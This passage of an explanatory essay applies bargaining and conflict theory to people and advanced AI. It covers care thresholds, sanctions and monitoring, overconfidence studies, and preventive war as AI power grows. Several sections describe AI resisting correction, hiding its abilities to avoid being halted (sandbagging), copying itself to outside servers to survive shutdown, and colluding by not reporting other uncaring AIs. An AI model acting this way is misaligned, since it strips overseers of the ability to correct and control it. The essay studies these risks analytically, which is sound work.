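Capability, κ, doesn't appear in the condition because it multiplies both sides and cancels. If θ = 0.5 and a deal gives people 40 per cent, an AI with κ = 10 produces 6 with the deal and 5 without it. With κ = 1,000, it produces 600 and 500. A more capable AI gains more from people's help but also does better alone, and both increase in proportion to κ.

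Growing capability can still be dangerous, because the result holds only while θ stays fixed. That requires the value of people's help to grow as fast as the AI's capability. If people contributed a fixed amount worth 5, they would supply half of the AI's output at κ = 10 but only 0.5 per cent at κ = 1,000, so θ would rise from 0.5 to 0.995. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that θ will rise with capability. New kinds of work that only people can do might keep appearing, in which case AI would still need people.

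Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. The split of the gains depends on the AI's bargaining power, p, which represents advantages such as patience and speed. As p approaches 1, people get only their disagreement payoff or the value of their upkeep, whichever is higher. With δ = 0.5, that is about 0.32, half the baseline, even if the AI depends on people completely. Mohseni also follows an illustrative path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise, along with people's losses from failed bargaining. On this path, exchange stops keeping people above the baseline when θ is about 0.34, well before the limit of two-thirds.

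If several AI systems competed for human partners, their bids could raise the human share to as much as 1 − θ. They would not bid higher, because the winner would then be worse off than without the partnership. But copies of the same model might decline to bid against each other.

### Leverage from threats

People might still have leverage over an AI that barely needs them if they could damage it. Let γ (gamma) be the loss they could inflict if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help. The most an uncaring AI would give them then rises to 1 − θ + γ. With θ = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, it would give up to 0.4, which is more than the one-third that people need.

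A deal that gives people 35 per cent would leave this AI producing 0.65κ. That is more than the 0.8κ − 0.2κ = 0.6κ it would get if bargaining failed, but less than the 0.8κ it could have if people did not exist. So the deal keeps the peace but is not a mutualism. The AI would also gain from any safe way to remove the threat, such as quietly securing its own power supply, so people would have to keep guarding their ability to carry out the threat.

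Even when θ is fixed, an AI's capability affects how much leverage people have. If people can destroy output worth 20, then γ is 0.2 for an AI with κ = 100 but only 0.02 for one with κ = 1,000. With θ = 0.8, the second AI would give at most 0.22. People would have to be able to destroy ten times as much output to keep the same leverage.

Mohseni recommends preserving people's ability to penalize AI, since it is the only leverage left once θ reaches 1. The penalty, γ, would then have to exceed one-third on its own. Carrying out a threat that large might also endanger people, especially if it meant cutting power to their own hospitals.

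### How much care would be enough

Without leverage, people depend on the AI's care. Suppose θ = 1, γ = 0 and the AI has all the bargaining power. It will keep giving people resources as long as the benefit to them, weighted by α, is greater than the loss to its own goal, weighted by 1 − α. When people have a third of the resources, a little more is worth about 1.10 per unit to them (3 × e^(−1)) and κ per unit to the AI. People therefore rise above the baseline only if

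α > κ / (κ + 1.10).

| AI's capability (κ) | Care required (α) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |

The AI has to care more about people as it becomes more capable because it loses more by giving up the same third of the resources. Stronger human bargaining would make little difference, since a mutualism at κ = 10 needs α of at least 0.84 however the gains are divided.

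The exact numbers depend on the units for the two payoffs, so no one could measure an α of 0.9 in a real system. For any fixed choice of units, though, the required care approaches 1 as κ grows, provided the AI's goals are what Mohseni calls insatiable: as the AI's capability grows, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. An AI trying to compute as many digits of pi as possible might have such goals. An AI that only had to keep a city's trains running would not, and the care required of it would level off below 1.

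Training could also teach an AI to care about the wrong thing. Suppose it values a proxy for people's welfare, such as reported satisfaction, and only half of that measure tracks their real payoff. At κ = 10, α = 0.92 would normally be enough care, but this AI would bargain like one with α = 0.85, which is too little.

One of Mohseni's lesser results bears directly on control. It assumes that people value being able to correct the AI as much as they value consumption, and that no amount of consumption would make up for losing that ability entirely. An AI with a modest, bounded goal might keep such people rich, but it would still have a reason to resist correction, which could interfere with its goal. In an example where the AI fully achieves its goal if left alone, its level of care for people, α, must be at least 0.17 for it to accept full human control that carries a 10 per cent chance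 of correction. If the chance is 50 per cent, α must be at least 0.5. An AI with all the bargaining power must therefore care more about people to accept better oversight, because that oversight is more likely to interfere with its goal.

### Who controls the bottleneck

The model has so far treated people as a single party, but an AI needs some people much more than others. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, each has a reason to undercut the rest, and the winner ends up with no more than it would get with no agreement. Mohseni shows that this happens however badly the AI needs the input. Leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as a single firm or a coalition of suppliers that refuse to compete with each other.

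Some of these bottlenecks in the AI industry get little public attention. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points to the firms that control chipmaking tools, materials, memory and packaging, and to the governments that can restrict exports. Customers can't switch quickly because qualifying a new supplier takes time. A bottleneck's owner therefore has great power at first, though presumably less once rivals have had years to catch up.

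Mohseni works through a case in which 5 per cent of the population controls what an AI with κ = 100 needs. This elite stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI to have α = 0.81 when θ is 0.5, and α = 0.96 when θ is 0.9. The gap comes from assuming that everyone else bargains less effectively and would lose more if bargaining failed. If they had the elite's values for both, they would also need no care from the AI at θ = 0.5.

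The number of people an AI needs can give a false sense of security. Cotra and Lee discuss a future where AI supplies all the expertise and directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, and that it would still take tens of millions of workers. If any able-bodied person could do the work, those workers would have very little leverage unless they organised. Cotra worries about a later stage, when an AI needs only a few thousand people or fewer, because it could then rely on people it had coerced or won over.

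### When uncaring AI spreads

Developers constantly copy, modify and retire AI systems, so the kind that matters is the one that becomes common. Mohseni supposes that AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A variant that cares about people gives them some of its resources, which puts it at a disadvantage against one that doesn't care and gives nothing.

Sanctions can cancel the disadvantage of caring variants. If monitors catch an uncaring variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, the expected sanction is σq. Uncaring variants spread when this is less than the share of resources that caring variants give up. Suppose caring variants give people a third of their resources. If monitors catch half of the uncaring variants and take half of their resources, the expected sanction is 0.25, and uncaring variants spread. If monitors catch 80 per cent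 and still take half, the expected sanction is 0.4, and uncaring variants die out.

The result changes if AI systems do the monitoring and uncaring ones don't report each other, because detection then gets worse as the uncaring systems multiply. If the detection rate starts at 80 per cent, uncaring variants die out if they make up less than about 17 per cent of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore wants monitors to come from outside the population they watch. Detection might also get worse if capable AI can hide its abilities.

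A sanction here can be any loss, such as when a developer retires a model or customers stop using it. These pressures are strong at present because companies mostly copy the models that people want to use. This looks more like selective breeding than natural selection, and it could favour AI that serves people well. Mohseni's assumption about growth better describes a future in which AI systems control their own resources.

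Lo and Zhao reach a related conclusion with a different argument. Copies of an AI share the same software and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable many of them at once. If people are quicker to restore systems that have treated them well, helping people insures an AI against such failures, and evolution can favour this behaviour. The insurance loses its value once AI can restore itself, and it can also weaken if AI systems become so numerous that people can restore only a small fraction of them.

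The arrangement also depends on people doing their part. Working out which systems deserve help costs money, and everyone shares the benefit, so each person is tempted to leave the job to others. Lo and Zhao also find that harsher penalties can backfire. If evaluators can't reliably tell good behaviour from a convincing imitation, heavy penalties favour AI that looks compliant or evades control. Mohseni doesn't account for this effect in the rule that a larger expected sanction is safer.

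The model does support one part of Butler's hope. If AI can't restore itself, it becomes more vulnerable to breakdowns as the human population shrinks, and it does people less harm as it becomes scarcer. Under the model's assumptions, AI then can't drive people to extinction, though the people who survive can still be badly off.

### How far the results depend on the numbers

Mohseni checked the model by running it twice at each of 16,384 combinations of seven parameters, including κ from 1 to 10,000 and θ from 0 to 1. In one run, the value of the AI's goals grew with its capability, and in the other it did not. The table shows how much care an AI needed for a mutualism.

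| Care required (α) | Value of goal grows with capability | Value of goal does not grow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (exchange is enough) | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Some, but below 0.9 | 21.1% | 63.2% |
| 0.9 to 0.9999 | 41.9% | 0% |
| Above 0.9999 | 0.2% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of the combinations Mohseni chose to try, not probabilities, and different ranges would have given different figures. The even spread of θ between 0 and 1, for instance, is a convenient assumption rather than an estimate of how likely each value is.

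The top row is the same in both columns, as expected if capability plays no part in exchange. But near-perfect care was necessary only when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, so the most alarming result depends entirely on that premise. Bargaining power also made a large difference. A deal that would put both sides above their baselines existed in 62.3 per cent of combinations, but exchange led to such a deal in only 36.8 per cent.

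### Comparative advantage

The best-known argument that AI will always need people comes from the economics writer Noah Smith. His *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The IC² Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* gives the example of a busy executive who could write her own emails but has better uses for her time.

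Suppose an AI server can design 100 bridges or write 100 letters in a day, and a person can design one bridge or write 50 letters. The server is better at both. But the server designs one fewer bridge for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only a fiftieth of a bridge. As long as servers are scarce, it is more productive to leave the letters to the person.

The argument fails if the resources that support the person could run another server. That server would write 100 letters instead of 50, so anyone who cared only about output would rather build it. As Mohseni notes, Smith recognises that if energy can be turned into computing, it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI. In the 2026 repost on the blog Noahpinion, Smith also stresses that the essay said well-paid human jobs were possible, not certain.

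Other critics focus on wages. *Why I'm worried about job loss* observes that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn only a fraction of today's pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which still have some uses but are far fewer than before the car, and adds that the market wage for much human work could fall below what a person needs to live. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues more broadly that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that would not hold with strong AI.

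In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage shows that people add something, so θ is below 1. To stay above the baseline in the example, they have to add more than a third of the AI's output and offer something the AI can't get more cheaply from other people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests that people have another lasting advantage because people care about other people. That could keep actors and nurses employed, but it gives no leverage over an uncaring AI, which would not pay for human company.

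### Institutions, cheap upkeep and being left alone

Some people expect institutions to protect human interests whatever AI can do. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) presents a more hopeful model, in which people and AI settle into a stable coexistence under suitable governance. Mohseni responds by asking who would enforce the rules once people had no leverage. If another AI enforced them, it would matter whether that AI cared about people. If people enforced them through AI that simply obeyed, everyone else would depend on whether the people giving the orders cared about them. Legal rights for AI face a similar difficulty, since an AI has less reason to keep trading with people as it needs them less.

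In a richer economy, people could need a much smaller share of resources. If s rose to 100, they could match the baseline with 1 per cent of the resources. An AI that cares enough to spare that much might be far easier to build than one willing to give up a third. Mohseni accepts this point. If resources become more productive in human hands as fast as the AI becomes more capable, the care required stops rising. With s equal to κ, for example, it stays at about 0.73 whether κ is 10 or 1,000.

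This seriously challenges the claim that AI must be almost perfectly aligned. Mohseni answers that people will always need some land, food and energy, while an open-ended goal can use up any amount. A wholly uncaring AI (θ = 1) also has no reason to keep people just because they need few resources, since every unit left to them is still a small loss to it.

Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI with no use for people might leave them alone. If it took nothing from them, δ would be 0 and they would keep the whole baseline even without a deal. Mohseni agrees, and concludes only that the mutualism would be over, since the AI would neither need people nor care about them. People would end up worse off only if the AI wanted something they have. It could get what it wants elsewhere, for instance in space, but while it is on Earth it would probably compete with people for energy and land.

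An AI that left people alone would still be outside anyone's control under the 2026 definition. People could live as well as before and still have no way to change what it did if it later found a use for their farmland.

### Unequal partners in biology

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted an extremely long time. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Their survival inside much larger hosts suggests that the weaker partner can be safe, but Mohseni finds two explanations for cases like this, and neither is very reassuring.

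A partnership between unequal partners depends partly on the stronger still needing the weaker, and it can end when that need does. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do what its mitochondrion did, and then lost the mitochondrion. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

The other explanation is that the stronger partner controls how the weaker one reproduces. Most mitochondrial genes have moved into the host's nucleus, which gives the host control. Farmers likewise decide which cattle breed. Domestic animals can be numerous and well fed, but their owners decide how they live. People in that position would have lost control of their future.

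The horses are a warning, but people have laws, votes and a say in how AI develops, whereas horses had no say in the design of the tractor. For now, people also choose which AI systems to copy and which to delete, so AI is the domesticated partner in Mohseni's comparison.

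## How misjudged strength can lead to conflict

People's leverage over an AI prevents conflict only if both sides judge it correctly. An AI that wrongly believes it could survive a shutdown attempt has little reason to fear one, and people who wrongly believe the attempt would work see no reason to offer the AI anything. In the basic bargaining model, some deal is always better for both sides than fighting, but this assumes they agree on w, the AI's chance of winning.

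### How disagreement rules out a deal

Suppose fighting would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake. The AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7, so it expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the total from fighting and won't accept less in a deal. People put the AI's chance at only 0.4, so they expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting and will concede at most 0.52. No deal can satisfy both, so they fight, although each side is acting sensibly on what it believes.

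In general, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1 / (1 − d), where d is the share that fighting destroys. Here d = 0.2, so the limit is 1.25. The estimates add up to 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, so no deal is possible.

| AI's chance, as the AI sees it | AI's chance, as people see it | Share destroyed (d) | Least the AI accepts | Most people concede | Deal possible? |
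| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.58 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.76 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.97 | No |

Disagreement about relative strength does not endanger peace when each side overrates the other, as in the third row, though people may then concede far more than they needed to. Two sides can also disagree more and still reach a deal when war would be more destructive. If fighting would destroy half of everything at stake, they can find a deal even if both are certain of victory. When the losses from fighting would be small, as they might be for an AI far stronger than people, a disagreement of two percentage points is enough to prevent a deal.

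### Uncertainty and disagreement

Goldstein gives seven reasons why the outcome of a war between people and AI would be unusually hard to predict. First, benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory. Three more reasons come from the novelty of the conflict. The two sides might fight over data and parts of the internet, with methods never used in war. They are also so different physically that a biological weapon, for instance, could be useless against one of them. And they have no earlier wars with each other to learn from. The last three reasons concern how AI works. People can't read its plans from its internal workings, it can behave unexpectedly in new situations, and it makes decisions far faster than people do.

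Uncertainty about the AI's strength is not enough on its own to cause a war. If both sides think the AI's chance of winning is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and both take 0.5 as their best guess, they can split the stakes evenly and avoid the damage of fighting. Goldstein accepts this, and offers three reasons to expect the two sides' estimates to differ.

People and AI may disagree about their relative strength because they analyse the same evidence differently. Baliga and Sjöström recount, for example, that before the First World War British leaders expected to win because of their country's financial strength, and German leaders because of their superior military technology and strategy. Both sides could be confident without secret information because they could disagree about which advantage would matter more.

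People may also be too sure of themselves. Goldstein expects many to assume that AI will always be a docile servant, and so to treat their own victory as certain. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whose view Mohseni cites, holds that AI will stay subservient however intelligent it becomes, because people set its goals. If LeCun is right, there is no opponent to bargain with. If he is wrong and officials rely on his view, the fourth row of the table describes their situation, and they offer the AI at most 0.2. An AI with a 30 per cent chance of winning would then fight, even though it had judged its own chances correctly.

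The third reason is bluffing. Each side gains from appearing stronger than it is, and a bluff is harder to detect when nobody knows much about AI capabilities.

### Why talking might not settle it

Baliga and Sjöström show why sharing information before a fight can fail when two sides disagree about their strength, even with an honest mediator and a binding peace treaty. In their version of the model, each side loses a fixed amount by fighting. Suppose this amount is 0.1, and that an AI is either strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 20 per cent chance. The AI knows which it is, but people think there is a one in four chance that it is strong.

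A strong AI expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it wants at least that much. If people gave 0.7 to any AI that claimed to be strong, a weak one would make the same claim, and people would always be left with 0.3. They would do better to fight, because their average chance of winning is 65 per cent, which makes fighting worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 to them.

A claim of strength is therefore believable only if making it carries a risk of war that a weak AI wouldn't take. With these numbers, Baliga and Sjöström's formula implies that people and a strong AI must fight at least 62.5 per cent of the time, however they negotiate, so the overall chance of war is at least 16 per cent. War becomes avoidable if people believe there is at least a two-thirds chance that the AI is strong, because they would then rather give every AI 0.7 than fight.

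In the model, knowing how strong an AI is matters more for avoiding this kind of war than knowing how much it would mind fighting. If both sides know the odds of winning, and only how much each would mind fighting is private, a split in proportion to those odds is acceptable to both. One side may still risk war by making a harsh take-it-or-leave-it offer.

The AI could try to prove its strength, but the proof can help its opponent weaken it. A rebel group that reveals who finances it helps the government cut off the money. Similarly, an AI that demonstrated how it could escape from its developer's servers would show the developer which flaw to repair.

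### How well AI systems judge their own chances

It would help avoid conflict if capable AI judged its own strength accurately, but language models so far tend to overrate themselves. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue against one another in 60 debates and privately estimate their chances of winning after each speech. The average estimate rose from 73 per cent after the opening speeches to 83 per cent at the end, when the models had read their opponents' arguments. Both sides put their chances above 75 per cent in 61.7 per cent of the debates. Two sides that confident could agree on a peaceful division only if fighting would destroy more than a third of the stakes.

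People make the same mistake. College debaters in an earlier study rated their chances of winning at 65 per cent on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

Those models are from early 2025 or before, but a much stronger one was also badly overconfident in August 2026. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. For the 87 that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 62 per cent, but it solved only nine, or about 10 per cent. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, since it solved four of the 17 it had rated at 75 per cent or higher and only five of the other 70.

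Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap, because it would tend to pick those whose difficulty it had most underestimated. But an AI looking for a way to defeat people would choose its plan the same way, so it would be prone to the same error.

Other tests have also found overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its success at computer tasks, by between 13 and 41 percentage points. Agents can be overconfident even after finishing the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes a case in which agents reviewing completed tasks predicted a 77 per cent success rate when the true rate was 22 per cent. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that all the models they tested were overconfident but made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates. In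 the bargaining model, a rational decision based on an inflated estimate is enough to start a war.

In *The Prompt War* (2025), an AI model's decisions about military intervention depended mostly on the chance of victory and domestic support, and less on military, economic and humanitarian costs. A decision-maker that gives too little weight to costs acts as if d were smaller than it is, which narrows the range of acceptable deals. In *Age of LLM* (2026), AI players in a strategy game accepted only one of 14 peace offers and three of 46 ceasefires.

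However, the game is weak evidence of overconfidence. A win earned three points and peace earned each side one, so if a loss earns nothing, a player with better than a one in three chance of winning should refuse peace. Two evenly matched players would therefore both be right to keep fighting, even if neither overestimated its chances.

No model in these studies was asked to estimate its chances against people trying to stop it. If the same overconfidence carried over to such a conflict, an AI might attack too early and lose. A failed attack could do great damage, but it would also reveal the danger while people could still recover.

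### Why very unequal sides still fight

Baliga and Sjöström point out that two sides can agree on which is stronger but disagree about how much stronger, and that this disagreement is enough to make war unavoidable. Wars between very unequal countries are common. Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities when it invaded in 2022, and in 1941 the American economy was more than four times the size of Japan's.

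*Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs, 2024) explains such wars with a model in which two sides can bargain or fight in each of two rounds. A side that wins decisively in the first round gets everything in both. This tempts the strong side to make a harsh offer and risk a war, because its opponent may collapse, and it would then never have to offer anything again. The weak side refuses if it thinks it can survive the first battle and that the strong side will then tire of fighting and offer better terms. Each side can see a way to win, but one depends on whether the weak side is strong enough to survive and the other on whether the strong side is willing to keep fighting.

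In the Pacific War, the United States aimed to destroy Japan's ability to make war. Japanese officials thought an American surrender was nearly impossible, but hoped that early successes or a British surrender might turn American public opinion against the war.

Something similar could happen between a developer and an AI that has copied itself to outside servers. The developer might expect one coordinated shutdown to remove every copy, leaving nothing to negotiate. The AI might expect a few copies to survive and the developer's customers to demand their service back before anyone could find every copy. Human reliance on AI would make the expectation about customers more reasonable.

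Political scientists dispute whether two rational sides can both be optimistic when they go to war. Skeptics argue that one side's willingness to fight suggests it expects to do well, which should make the other less confident. Debs replies that an opponent willing to fight may be strong, or it may be weak and very determined, so a strong side can see it refuse an offer and still reasonably expect to win.

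This defence shows that mutual optimism is possible between rational opponents, but not how common it is. In the experiments with language models, the models became more confident after reading their opponents' arguments, which suggests a simpler way that war could start.

### When a capable AI would hide its strength

Bluffing makes an AI look stronger. An AI that expects people to stop it for being too capable has the opposite incentive, which Mohseni analyses in a separate model. People test an AI and then either halt it or let it continue. A highly capable AI can show its ability or hide it at some cost, and the test catches some of those that hide. Whether an AI is capable has no bearing on whether it is misaligned. Mohseni proves that every highly capable AI hides, in any equilibrium where each type of AI follows a fixed choice, if three conditions hold:

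- people would halt an AI if all they knew was that it was highly capable;
- highly capable AIs are rare enough that people let an AI continue when it looks weak;
- hiding costs less than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of not being caught.

Suppose continuing to operate is worth 10 to the AI, hiding its ability lowers its payoff by 2, and the test catches 20 per cent of AIs that hide. An AI that shows its ability gets nothing because people halt it, while one that hides can expect 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6.

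Suppose also that people gain 5 from a weak AI and 10 from a capable, aligned one, but lose 100 from a capable, misaligned one. If one in five capable AIs is misaligned, people lose 12 on average by letting a capable AI continue, so halting it makes sense. They will let weak-looking AIs continue if no more than about 34 per cent of all AIs are capable. Above that level, hiding capability no longer reliably works, and the model has no equilibrium with fixed choices.

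People then learn very little from the test. If 10 per cent of AIs are highly capable, an AI that appears weak still has about an 8 per cent chance of being highly capable. Hiding also reduces people's expected gain per AI tested from 4.5 to about 3.5.

An aligned AI hides its ability for the same reason as a misaligned one, and may have a stronger motive because it also values the good it could do for people. If it counts half of the 10 that people would gain, hiding is worth 0.8 × 15 − 2 = 10 to it. An AI caught hiding its ability expected people to halt it and wanted to continue, but this is true of both kinds, so it doesn't prove bad intent.

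This conclusion depends on what "aligned" means. In Mohseni's model, an aligned AI cares about how well off people are, and deceiving them has no greater downside for it than for a misaligned AI. An AI that developers had successfully trained to be honest, or to leave such decisions to people, might refuse to hide, however much good it expected to do by hiding. If an AI trained in this way did hide, that would suggest that the training had failed, but not necessarily that the AI meant any harm.

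Researchers have already produced language models that hide their abilities by deliberately underperforming on tests, as in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) shows theoretically that rational agents underperform when their survival depends on the test.

Hidden abilities also make the opening example more realistic. An AI that has concealed its best abilities may correctly estimate its chance of winning at 0.7, while people who trust the test results estimate it at 0.4. The AI can't easily correct their estimate, because proving its strength would lead them to halt it.

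### Better measurement and better rules

Goldstein proposes testing AIs for the abilities that would matter in a conflict, and doing more research on interpretability, which tries to work out what an AI is doing by examining its internals. Both could correct human overconfidence, and interpretability might also reveal abilities that an AI was hiding. But both mostly inform humans, so an AI that underrates human defences would still be too confident. Explaining those defences to the AI could help it get past them.

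Measurement would also have to be very good to deter an AI from hiding its abilities. In the example, a test would have to catch more than 80 per cent of hidden ability to make hiding not worthwhile. If it caught half, the AI's expected gain from hiding would still be 3.

Goldstein also suggests designing AI that analyses evidence as people do, so that both sides reach similar estimates. This would help with disagreements like the one between Britain and Germany, but not if both sides tended to overrate themselves. When Prasad and Nguyen had models debate identical copies of themselves, in 35 per cent of the debates both sides still claimed more than a 75 per cent chance of winning. When they told the models that their chance was exactly 50 per cent, the average estimate began at 50 and rose only to 57, and there was no debate in which both sides claimed more than 75. Reliable information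 about the odds may therefore do more good than similar ways of thinking, but nobody has such information about a war with AI.

Goldstein also recommends wargames, and governments have started to take part in them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants had to advise the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a central need. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. Such exercises can get officials used to the idea that an AI might be an opponent. But they can't supply the missing record of real conflicts, so any odds taken from them would depend on what the designers assumed the AI could do.

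Mohseni proposes that capability alone should not decide whether an AI is halted, since such a rule gives every capable AI a reason to hide. One alternative is to let an AI that reveals its ability continue under restrictions. In the example, an AI that cares only about its own operation would stop hiding if the restrictions left it with more than 7.5 of the 10 it gets from running freely. People would learn which AIs were highly capable, but one in five of those would be misaligned and still running. Averaged over all the AIs that revealed their ability, people would gain 8 from the aligned ones and lose 20 from the misaligned ones. To be better for people than halting them all, the restrictions would have to prevent more than 60 per cent of the harm, or more than 70 per cent if they also reduced people's gain by a quarter. They would have to do this while taking away less than a quarter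 of what the AI gets from running freely.

A rule could instead halt capable AIs only if evidence about their goals suggested they were misaligned. Aligned AIs would then have much less reason to hide their abilities. A misaligned AI would have a reason to fake its goals as well as its abilities, so the rule would work only as well as people could tell real alignment from fake.

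## How shifting power undermines agreements

Two sides can know each other's strength exactly and still fight if that strength is about to change. In this commitment problem, both sides prefer a deal to fighting, but the deal fails because the side that expects to be weaker next year can't count on a stronger opponent to keep it. That side therefore has a reason to fight while its odds are good.

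### Fighting now or bargaining later

Suppose people and an AI have 1 unit of resources to divide now and another unit later. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.2 now and will be 0.8 later. A war now would destroy a fifth of each unit, and the winner would keep the rest. Fighting now is worth an expected 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 units to people and 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.32 to the AI.

In the first round, peace can give people at most the whole unit. In the second round, a war would be worth only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to them, so an AI that could dictate terms would offer barely more than that. Peace therefore gives people at most about 1.16 in total, and they do better by attacking at once.

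Both sides would be better off than in a war if the AI could bind itself to leave people between 0.28 and 0.68 of the second unit. If it left them half, for example, people would end up with 1.5 and the AI with 0.5. But when the time came, the AI could take 0.84, so people have no reason to believe such a promise.

Fearon stresses that the weakening side in such a case fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack. It also has its own commitment problem. If people could bind themselves to fight in the second round rather than accept a bad offer, the AI would have to offer them more, up to 0.36, since it expects only 0.64 from fighting. People would then get 1.36 from peace and wouldn't attack. But once the AI was strong, they would be tempted to take whatever it offered.

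So the outcome can depend on who sets the terms later, as well as on how strong the AI becomes. All the values in this table are values to people:

| AI's later chance of winning | Peace, if the AI sets later terms | Peace, if people set later terms | Fighting now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.28 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.28 |

If the AI sets the later terms, people attack once they expect its chance of winning to rise above 0.65. If they expect it to rise above 0.9, they attack no matter who sets the terms.

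### How fast is too fast

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side could secure by fighting increases, in a single step, by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. If the contest goes on indefinitely and both sides are patient, that means a sudden rise in the AI's chance of winning of more than

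d / (1 − d).

The limit is 25 percentage points when d = 0.2 and about 67 when d = 0.4, so the prospect of a very destructive war makes people more willing to live with a growing AI.

Bargaining is easier when the AI's power rises more slowly. Suppose each year's resources count for 90 per cent as much as the previous year's, and the AI's chance of winning will again go from 0.2 to 0.8. If this happens within a year, people attack. If it happens in even steps and people set the terms each year, they prefer peace when the rise takes six years, but not when it takes five. Over six years, they can keep everything during the rise, and the AI's larger share comes late enough to matter less. If the AI sets the terms, the rise has to take about twelve years for people to prefer peace.

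The slow version avoids a war but does not change the final outcome. After the six years, the AI permanently takes 64 per cent of the resources.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that declining powers attack. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, meaning one fought to stop a rival from getting stronger. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russia's army. But Fearon doubts that this fear alone produced the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves. The theory is also hard to test statistically. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a test must measure how much stronger leaders expected a rival to become,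 which data on observed power don't show.

### Why AI might gain power suddenly

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect dangerous shifts in AI's power. First, AI improves fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, and they have a financial incentive to keep adding both. Second, some abilities appear suddenly. Third, AI that helps to improve AI could set off a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Rapid shifts are dangerous because they leave the weakening side little time to build up its strength, find allies or reach an agreement.

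Goldstein's evidence for sudden jumps is a 2022 finding that language models trained with more computing abruptly became able to do tasks they had failed at before. But a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a sudden gain in power. If a test gives no credit for partly correct answers, scores can jump while the underlying ability improves smoothly.

Conversely, smooth progress in ability can produce a sudden shift in power. The contest formula raises the ratio of the two sides' strengths to an exponent. If the exponent is 1, an AI has to become 16 times as strong to go from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance of winning, but if the exponent is 5, it only has to become about 74 per cent stronger. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons is therefore more worrying if the exponent is high.

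Unlike a rival country, AI is built by people, and for now developers decide whether and when to train a larger model. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that choice matters between states too, because most large and rapid power shifts come from deliberate military investment. In their model, if the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If a state can hide its build-up, it may be tempted to finish arming before its rival can respond, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

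When an AI improves itself on servers its developer monitors, the developer has a better chance of seeing its power grow. If the AI might have copied itself elsewhere, that growth is harder to detect, and people might shut down a harmless system on suspicion. But seeing the growth helps only if somebody is willing to act, and a developer that fears its competitors may carry on even as it watches the AI become more powerful.

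### Deals over self-improvement and off-switches

Sometimes two sides bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Before the Winter War of 1939, the Soviet Union wanted Finland to give up some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for defending Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the advantage to press for more.

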